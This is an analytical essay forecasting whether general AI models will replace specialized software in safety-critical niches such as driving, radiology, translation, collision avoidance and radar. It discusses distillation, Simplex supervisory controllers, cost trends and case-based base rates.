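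Weather agents divide the work in a similar way. The language model in *Zephyrus* (2025) writes code that searches weather records and runs forecasting models and climate simulations, though the frontier models of the time still failed on hard questions. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, found no good evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialized forecasting models. Language models have an advantage in using information that the numbers don't yet reflect, such as news or a policy announcement.

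### Training a small model from a large one

In *distillation*, a small model learns to copy a large one's outputs. If a recording shows a human driver slowing down for a cyclist, it gives the small model only one right answer. A large model might rate slowing down at 70 percent, changing lanes at 25 percent and keeping speed at 5 percent, so the small model also learns how the large model rates the alternatives. Training typically minimizes −Σ t·ln(s), where t is the large model's probability for each option and s is the small model's. The total is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

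Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses distillation to fit its driving models into a car. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its large foundation model has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, radar and lidar (laser scanner) data to locate objects. The slow part is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then tuned it on driving data. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, the slow part can signal that the car should turn around. Another component uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

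Waymo adapts this foundation model into three large "teacher" models. One drives, one simulates traffic and one, called the Critic, looks for bad driving. All three are too big for everyday use, so Waymo distills each into a smaller "student". The driving student runs in the car, and the other two run in the data center, where they test new versions of the driver and search its logs for mistakes.

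Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based program in the car that checks every path the driving model proposes and blocks any that would break a physical limit or risk a collision.

Waymo's large model is a foundation model built for driving, and the general model, Gemini, has a narrow role, mainly supplying knowledge of unusual scenes. Waymo cites police hand signals as a situation where the vision-language model is crucial. Three months after publishing that example, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its robotaxis because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall does not show which component was at fault.

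Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three in total against 58).

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on streets other than freeways in the same areas, including drunk and tired drivers. Waymo weights the human figures toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, but it cannot account for the time of day. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

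The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, found in its own study that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The study counted crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The reduction ranged from 35 percent in San Francisco to 76 percent in Phoenix, but in Austin Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, in a small sample (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)). These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much distillation or Gemini contributed.

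### A simple controller that supervises a complex one

Engineers often guard against computer failures by running several copies of a program and using the majority's output. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, pointed out two weaknesses. First, identical copies share design errors. Second, if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version takes over the system.

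Their alternative, *Simplex*, has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

The monitor does not judge whether the complex controller's command is the best one. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that command. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers an hour) toward a stopped truck. The simple controller can only brake, at 6 meters per second squared, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The monitor checks ten times a second. Before it leaves the complex controller in charge for another tenth of a second, it assumes the worst command, which is to accelerate at 3 meters per second squared:

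- During that tenth of a second, the car travels 2.0 meters and reaches 20.3 meters per second.
- While the brakes respond, it travels another 20.3 × 0.2 = 4.1 meters.
- Braking to a stop takes 20.3²/(2 × 6) = 34.3 meters.

The monitor therefore leaves the complex controller in charge only if the truck is at least 40.4 meters away. At 41 meters it does not intervene. If the car holds its speed, the gap a tenth of a second later is 39 meters, and the monitor switches to the simple controller. The simple controller needs 37.3 meters to stop the car, so the car stops 1.7 meters from the truck. The guarantee holds for any complex controller, including a neural network, as long as the assumptions about the brakes and the maximum acceleration are right.

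Cautious assumptions make the complex controller less useful. If engineers assume that the road is always wet and the car can brake at only 3 meters per second squared, the monitor takes over at about 75 meters even on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem with a system that recalculates the safe region for current conditions and chooses among several verified controllers. In tests on path-following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults.

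Physical damage can also invalidate the calculation. If the brakes fail, the car will not stop in the distance the monitor calculated. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a second monitor that checks for such changes, and a simple controller designed to tolerate some of them.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes its two flight controllers. A sophisticated one normally flies the aircraft, and a simpler one uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the simpler one can handle. Sha's design also requires that faults in the sophisticated controller's software cannot corrupt or delay the simpler controller, and partitioned aircraft computers provide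 this separation.

Engineers have begun to apply Simplex to AI agents. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations where failure has serious consequences. AI agents propose actions, and a rules engine either accepts them or falls back on validated software, such as a program that keeps aircraft apart. Like the proofs about small collision-avoidance networks, this works only when engineers can state the limits as rules, which they cannot do for a chatbot's medical diagnosis. Waymo's path checker can test physical limits, but it is itself AI-based, so it does not offer the same guarantee as a simple verified controller.

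### Limits of time, energy, connection and repeatability

Anti-lock brakes typically adjust the pressure every 5 to 10 milliseconds, and fly-by-wire computers typically update an aircraft's control surfaces every 10 to 25 milliseconds. A frontier general model in a data center usually takes half a second or more to start a short answer, and many seconds if it reasons first. A car on a freeway travels about 30 meters in one second. Waymo calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control", so the slow part of its system only advises the fast one. Waymo also designed its own chip to shorten its cars' reaction time, CBT News reported in August 2026.

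The slowest response matters more than the average, as it does in a missile interceptor. A small network does the same number of calculations every time, so engineers can work out its longest running time in advance. A general model's answers vary in length, and its response time also depends on how many other people are using the data center.

Some devices have too little energy for a large model. A pacemaker must run for about ten years on a battery that holds roughly 10,000 joules, which allows an average of about 30 microwatts. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts, which would drain that battery in about 14 seconds.

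Other devices cannot rely on a connection. A submerged submarine has almost no bandwidth, and a robotaxi still has to brake if it loses its signal. A company can run an open-weight general model on its own computers, but those computers need space, power and cooling.

Repeatability matters when people compare results over time. If a program's measurements of the same tumor can vary by 15 percent, a tumor that has not changed may seem to have grown. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and their suppliers replace them often. *NeuroAgent* (2026) therefore recommends using them to plan an analysis and leaving the measurements to programs that always give the same output for the same input. The general model can still choose a different program on a later run, so the hospital also has to record which programs the model used.

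### Who has the user, the budget and the decision

In the brain MRI system, the doctor talks to the general model and still makes the decision. The model's supplier receives the 5 to 20 cents per run. The specialized tools do the measuring, but their makers have lost contact with the user. This absorption leaves them in a weak position, because if a general model learned to outline tumors equally well, the hospital could drop the outlining tool without the doctor noticing. A specialized company can keep that contact by running the system that calls the tools, as Harrison.ai does with Harrison.Rad's agent setup.

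Waymo uses Gemini in training, but riders still use Waymo's app and pay Waymo. Inside the car, larger models have replaced the separate modules the industry once used to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. These are also driving models, so a general model has not displaced a specialized one. Regulators decide where the cars may run, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

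In a Simplex system, the simple controller sets the limits within which the complex one may act, and the manufacturer cannot remove the simple controller without losing the safety guarantee. This would still be true if a general model took over the complex controller's job. Share of use is therefore a misleading measure of displacement, since the complex controller may run the machine for all but a few seconds a year.

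## Forecasting which safety-critical niches general models will take over

Past contests between general and specialized systems are the starting point for a forecast. The table lists twelve, with the general system named first. The last column shows the years from the first dated claim or test to the outcome, or to now if both systems are still competing.

| Case | Sales volume of the general system | Speed of its improvement | Private data | Limits of time and energy | Approval barrier | Outcome | Years |
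|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors against custom supercomputer processors | Far higher | About 50% a year | None | Memory speed | None | Displacement | 9 |
| PC processors against chess chips | Far higher | About 50% a year | None | None | None | Displacement | 9 |
| Commercial processors against custom sonar computers | Far higher | About 50% a year | Recordings made at sea | Space on board | The Navy's own tests | Absorption | About 5, to the first submarine |
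| Shared aircraft computers against separate boxes | Somewhat higher | Moderate | None | Fixed deadlines | High | Absorption | Over 10 |
| The JTRS software radio against single-purpose radios | Low | Slow | None | Size, heat, power | High | Specialized radios stayed | 14 |
| CPUs against GPUs in supercomputers | High for both | 8–22% a year | None | Power | None | Return to specialization | 7 |
| GPUs against Bitcoin mining chips | Far higher | Fast | None | Electricity cost | None | Return to specialization | About 1 |
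| GPUs against the Anton simulator | Far higher | Fast | None | Steps in strict order | None | Coexistence | 18 so far |
| Frontier general models against chess engines | High | Fast | None | Cost per game | None | Engines stayed | 1 so far |
| General models against translation engines | High for both | Fast | Little | None | Human review of some texts | Absorption | About 2 |
| GPT-4 against finance and medical language models | Far higher | Fast | Some | None | None for most text | Displacement on tests, with little data on use | Under 1 |
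| Frontier general models against medical imaging software | Far higher | Fast | Large archives | Hundreds of slices per scan | High | Specialized software stayed | 1 so far |

### Rules and the cases that strain them

A general system that sells in far larger numbers and improves quickly usually takes over the computing, even if the product around it stays specialized. Supercomputers, chess chips and sonar fit this rule. Bitcoin mining fits less well, because GPUs had both advantages and specialized chips still replaced them within about a year. The mining calculation never changed, so miners gained nothing from flexible hardware.

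Specialized systems win work back when general ones improve more slowly, as happened with CPUs in supercomputing. Google's TPU is an exception, since Google designed it while GPUs were improving quickly. The company had enough computing work of one kind to cover the cost.

Private data protects a specialized model only while the developers of general models cannot buy or reproduce something similar. BloombergGPT fits this pattern, since most of its financial text came from the web. MedGemma fits less well, because its lead over Gemini did not track the amount of private data behind it. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that high-stakes work in one field favors specialized systems. But they also cite GPT-4 outperforming BloombergGPT as an example of a general model becoming both more accurate and broader by increasing its internal complexity.

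Where an outside body approves each function, general systems tend to enter as components, as they did in aircraft. The Navy's sonar fits this pattern poorly because the Navy was both buyer and judge and did not wait for its own late tests. The strength of an approval barrier therefore depends on who controls it as well as how strict the tests are.

When time or energy is tightly limited, a specialized component still does the central work and general computers handle the rest. Anton is the clearest example. NASA's Mars helicopter is a partial exception, because its need for speed led its designers to use a phone processor instead of a specialized chip.

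### How far the base rate moves

These rules rest on only a few cases, which are not independent. PC sales paid for the chips that overtook custom supercomputers, chess hardware and the Navy's sonar computers, so those three cases are closer to one observation than three. Anyone who draws up such rules also already knows the outcomes and can fit the rules to them.

A forecast also depends on what we count as displacement and when we consider a takeover complete. Google Translate's use of Gemini is absorption if we are tracking the product, but displacement if we are tracking the engine. The sonar takeover took about five years if we count to the first submarine with the new system, and more than 25 if we count until every submarine had it.

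The share of cases that ended in displacement depends on which ones we count:

| Set of cases | Displacement | Displacement or absorption |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, counting GPT-4's win on tests | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| All twelve, not counting it | 2 of 12 (17%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| The eight cases without general AI models | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| The four high-stakes cases (sonar, aircraft, radios, medical images) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
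| All twelve plus five failed makers or products (ETA, Multiflow, Lisp Machines Inc., ClearSpeed, the Cell chip) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The last row includes companies and products as well as markets, which makes displacement look much more common. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) takes a similar view of the period when general chips were improving quickly, describing the few specialized research supercomputers as financially unsustainable and short-lived.

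*High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science* offers a counterexample, the GRAPE machines that astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo built to simulate gravity. An ordinary workstation ran most of the program, and the special hardware calculated only the forces between stars. The first general-purpose computer with similar performance was one that Intel completed in 1997 to simulate nuclear weapons. *The Hardware Lottery* reaches a different verdict partly because it measures success by whether specialized machines paid for themselves, while the astrophysicists measure it by whether GRAPE solved problems that no general computer could.

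The most relevant row shows no displacements in four high-stakes cases, but four is a very small sample. If the true chance of displacement were 50 percent and the cases were independent, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no displacements in four cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from few trials, adds one displacement and one non-displacement to the record, which gives (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 percent.

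### The break-even formula applied to AI

The break-even formula for chips, (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT), also works for AI models. T becomes the number of years a company uses a specialized model unchanged while general models get cheaper, and the lead becomes how many times more work per dollar the specialized model does at the start.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That makes r, the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement, about 2.57. At that rate, a specialized model must start with a lead of about 33 times if it needs two years to pay off, and about 5 times if it needs one. When general chips improved 48 percent a year, a specialized chip with a two-year life needed a lead of only 1.5 times.

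The answer depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score gets older, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

| Yearly fall in the general model's cost | Lead needed for 6 months | For 1 year | For 2 years |
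|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.5 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 13-fold | 2.0 | 4.7 | 33 |
| 24.5-fold | 2.5 | 7.3 | 94 |

*The Price of Progress* also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that token prices may fall by up to 1,000-fold a year at some performance levels. At that rate, a specialized model with a two-year life would need a lead of about 72,000-fold, so buying a fixed model would never make sense.

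These figures overstate the pressure on specialized models in safety-critical work. They measure the price of reaching a fixed score, so a lower price doesn't mean fewer errors. The hospital in the earlier example pays ten cents for a general model to read a head scan and $4 for a radiologist to check the result. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the cost per scan drops only from $4.10 to $4.01. The hospital saves a substantial amount only when the model becomes reliable enough, and a regulator confident enough, for the checks to stop.

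Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its index of benchmark scores.

The formula also assumes that the specialized model never changes, but its maker can rebuild it on each new general model, as developers of translation models do. A model rebuilt every six months needs a lead of only 2 at the 13-fold rate, and one rebuilt monthly needs about 1.1.

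Rebuilding a specialized system can be very cheap. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write specialized SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. Engineers use them to check circuits and software. The researchers sorted formulas into 189 families by origin. For each family, they gave the model 80 percent of the formulas, had it write a new solver from scratch, and tested the solver on the rest.

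Each solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce, on average. The solvers were about five times as fast as the best of four past competition winners, even counting the time to check their answers, though they lost on about a third of the families. One recognized formulas that described rooks on a chessboard and determined by counting whether the rooks would fit. The researchers then combined over a hundred prototypes into a general solver, which won its track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

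Green and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where a computer can measure performance and check each result. A SAT solver's answer comes with either values that satisfy the formula or a proof that none exist. A small, verified program can check either one, so nobody has to trust the solver's code. No such program exists for chest X-ray reports, so a radiologist has to check them.

Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a maker who retrains a medical model generally needs new FDA approval, so a specialized product cannot keep up with every new model release. But a general model sold for the same use would face the same rule, so its improvements would reach hospitals one clearance at a time rather than at a rate of 13-fold a year.

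### Scoring earlier forecasts

Forecasts about hardware have been fairly accurate. Brooks and Hennessy were close to right about the market for vector supercomputers. Thompson and Spanuth were right about the direction for accelerators in supercomputers but too cautious about the speed. Forecasts about expert work have been less accurate, and Geoffrey Hinton's is the best known.

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and that people should stop training new ones. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has since grown by about 10 percent and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. US radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 positions that year, according to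 Mousa. The technologists who take the scans are also in short supply. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area needs about 600 more of them, though Jones helps run a program that trains them.

The advice about training was therefore wrong. An aging population and wider insurance coverage also raised demand, so the growth does not show that AI had no effect on the work. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. Even for image analysis, the forecast was mostly wrong at ten years, because radiologists outscored every model on the hard cases in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam. It was closer to correct on some narrow tasks, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed.

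Mousa gives three reasons why models that scored well on tests did not replace radiologists. Their performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals outside their training data. Regulators demand much more evidence for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often exclude it. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took 36 percent of radiologists' time, though the share is probably higher for those who work remotely and only read scans.

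Payment is a further obstacle, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Faster reading can also increase demand. When US hospitals replaced film with digital images, they ordered more scans, and imaging per insured patient rose 60 percent from 2000 to 2008.

Some of these barriers are weakening. In September 2026, European certification allowed software from the company Vara to report normal breast screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* responds that AI is not ready to do so at any meaningful scale.

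A forecast is easier to score if it includes a probability. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If "completely obvious" means 95 percent, Hinton's forecast scores 0.90, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

### Three views of the next few years

Some writers expect scaled-up general systems to take over most work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, though he says it might not. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that more computing power drives progress, but expects physical research to advance less than digital work. Sutton's argument that general methods win as computation grows supports this view. If the view is right, any lead held by specialized systems is temporary, and the main question is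 when it will end.

The best reply is that a system able to do all remote work would be a very good engineer. To keep two aircraft apart, a good engineer would build a small, fast program and prove that it works, which is roughly what GPT-5.6 Sol did with SAT solvers. General AI could then take over the engineering while the device in the cockpit stayed specialized.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of their effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. It builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research,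 expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents.

The case table gives Kapoor and colleagues some support. The nine finished contests took a median of seven years, and the three that had to pass formal tests or approval took about five, more than ten and 14 years. The strongest objection is that organizations are slow only where they control access. US doctors took up AI tools for medical questions without waiting for hospitals to reorganize, partly because Congress had exempted much text-based advice from device rules. A similar exemption for tools that interpret images could sharply shorten the delay. Kapoor and colleagues would partly agree, since they treat bottlenecks as the start of the analysis and want institutions to reform.

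Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a different end point. Drexler expects AI to automate its own development and produce a growing range of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Some services would build others, so society could have very capable AI without relying on one general agent. The cheap SAT solvers are the closest existing evidence for this outcome.

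Bounded products can share one company's general models, as most of Doctorina's agents do. Drexler could therefore be right about what customers buy even if a few companies' models run most of those products, and a flaw in one model would then reach every service built on it. Separate specialists also need separate testing, which costs little for SAT solvers and a great deal for medical devices.

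### Five forecasts

The probabilities below are the author's judgment, based on the record of the four high-stakes cases and adjusted for the circumstances of each niche. Displacement and absorption both refer to the work that software does in a niche, so either can count even if a person checks the output. Open-weight general models count as general models, but a general model that a company has trained further for one field counts as a specialized or domain model.

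| Niche | Displacement by end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | Absorption by end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting chest X-ray reports (US) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | A survey of 100 hospitals on which model wrote the drafts, checked against FDA summaries |
| CT triage (US) | Under 1% | 2% | 1% | 8% | The same survey, for the model that raised the alerts |
| Translating discharge instructions (US) | 30% | 45% | 35% | 35% | A survey of hospital language services on which software wrote the drafts |
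| Airborne collision avoidance (airliners) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Certification records for equipment in service |
| Radar signal processing (military and air traffic) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | 1% | Makers' specifications for the detection step in radars in service |

Chest X-ray drafting is the most open medical niche because no drafting product has FDA clearance, so none has an established position. If none has clearance at the end of 2028, both forecasts for that year will be wrong. Demand is strong. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* cites research showing that Medicare outpatients waited roughly twice as long for imaging results in 2024 as in 2022. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Aidoc is developing drafts that cover more than 100 findings.

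Aidoc and Harrison.ai both rely on their own radiology models, and Harrison.ai released a new generation, Harrison.Rad 2, in November. A general model is more likely to enter radiology through existing reporting software. Microsoft, for example, sells the widely used PowerScribe and has access to OpenAI's models. The radiologist signs every report, which limits the harm of a bad draft. If the FDA cleared a drafting tool built on a general model before 2029, later products could cite it as a predicate, and the 2031 figure for absorption should rise to about 40 percent.

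CT triage leaves less room for general models. Aidoc's cleared software already uses a domain foundation model to cover 14 conditions from one scan, so the company has little reason to pay for a frontier model that handles hundreds of slices badly. Radiology's archives also give domain models an advantage, and other developers are building them. In September 2026, Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reported that the journal *Science* had published a paper on Alibaba's general medical-imaging model, where "general" means broad within medicine. General models would most likely take over by choosing which detectors to run, as in the brain MRI system with 24 tools, but triage has little need for this because the software can run all its detectors on every scan.

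Discharge translation is the niche that general models are most likely to take over. They already beat Google Translate on real discharge instructions, the software needs no approval, and the federal rule on human review applies equally to every translation engine. Whether general models displace translation products or are absorbed into them depends mostly on how hospitals buy translation. A general model displaces the product if a hospital gets translations from it through its records software, but is absorbed if the hospital keeps using Google Translate, which now includes Gemini.

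The remaining 35 percent for 2028 covers dedicated models, which can match the best general ones at far lower cost and run on the hospital's own computers. The advantage of running locally is shrinking, because the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The forecast does not cover instructions that go out in English or through a human translator alone, though a survey could find that most do.

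Airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft about once a second and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision could be less than a minute away. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. A general model in one aircraft would have to follow the coordination protocol exactly and respond on time in every encounter, without a data link to the ground.

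Even specialized replacements are adopted slowly. Research on the newer ACAS X system began around 2008, its standard came out in 2018, and most airliners still use the older system. No plausible process could certify a general model and install it across most of the fleet by 2031. A general model might help engineers write or check the software for a later system, but the equipment in the aircraft would still be specialized.

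Radar's basic detection step compares the returning signal with a copy of the transmitted pulse. Engineers proved in the 1940s that this *matched filter* gives the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio for a known pulse in random noise, so no general model, however capable, can improve on it.

The data rate is also far higher than in anything people use such models for. A radar with 32 channels, each sampled 50 million times a second, produces 1.6 billion samples a second. If a model read each sample as one token at $1 per million tokens, it would cost $1,600 a second. If prices fell 13-fold every year for five years, that would drop below half a cent a second, so price alone would not rule out the idea by 2031. The time limit would still rule it out, because the radar has to finish processing each batch of pulses within milliseconds, on the power available in an aircraft or a missile. *Trends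 in Processor Architecture* (2018) notes that specialized units can be much more energy-efficient than general ones, but that their cost is spread over fewer uses.

Learned models have their best opportunity in the harder steps, such as separating a drone from birds or a real target from jamming, where the present method has not been proven optimal. Small networks trained on radar data suit those steps better than a general model because they can run within the same time limit. The 1 percent probability of absorption by 2031 allows for general models that choose the radar's settings between scans, where a delay of a second or two may not matter.
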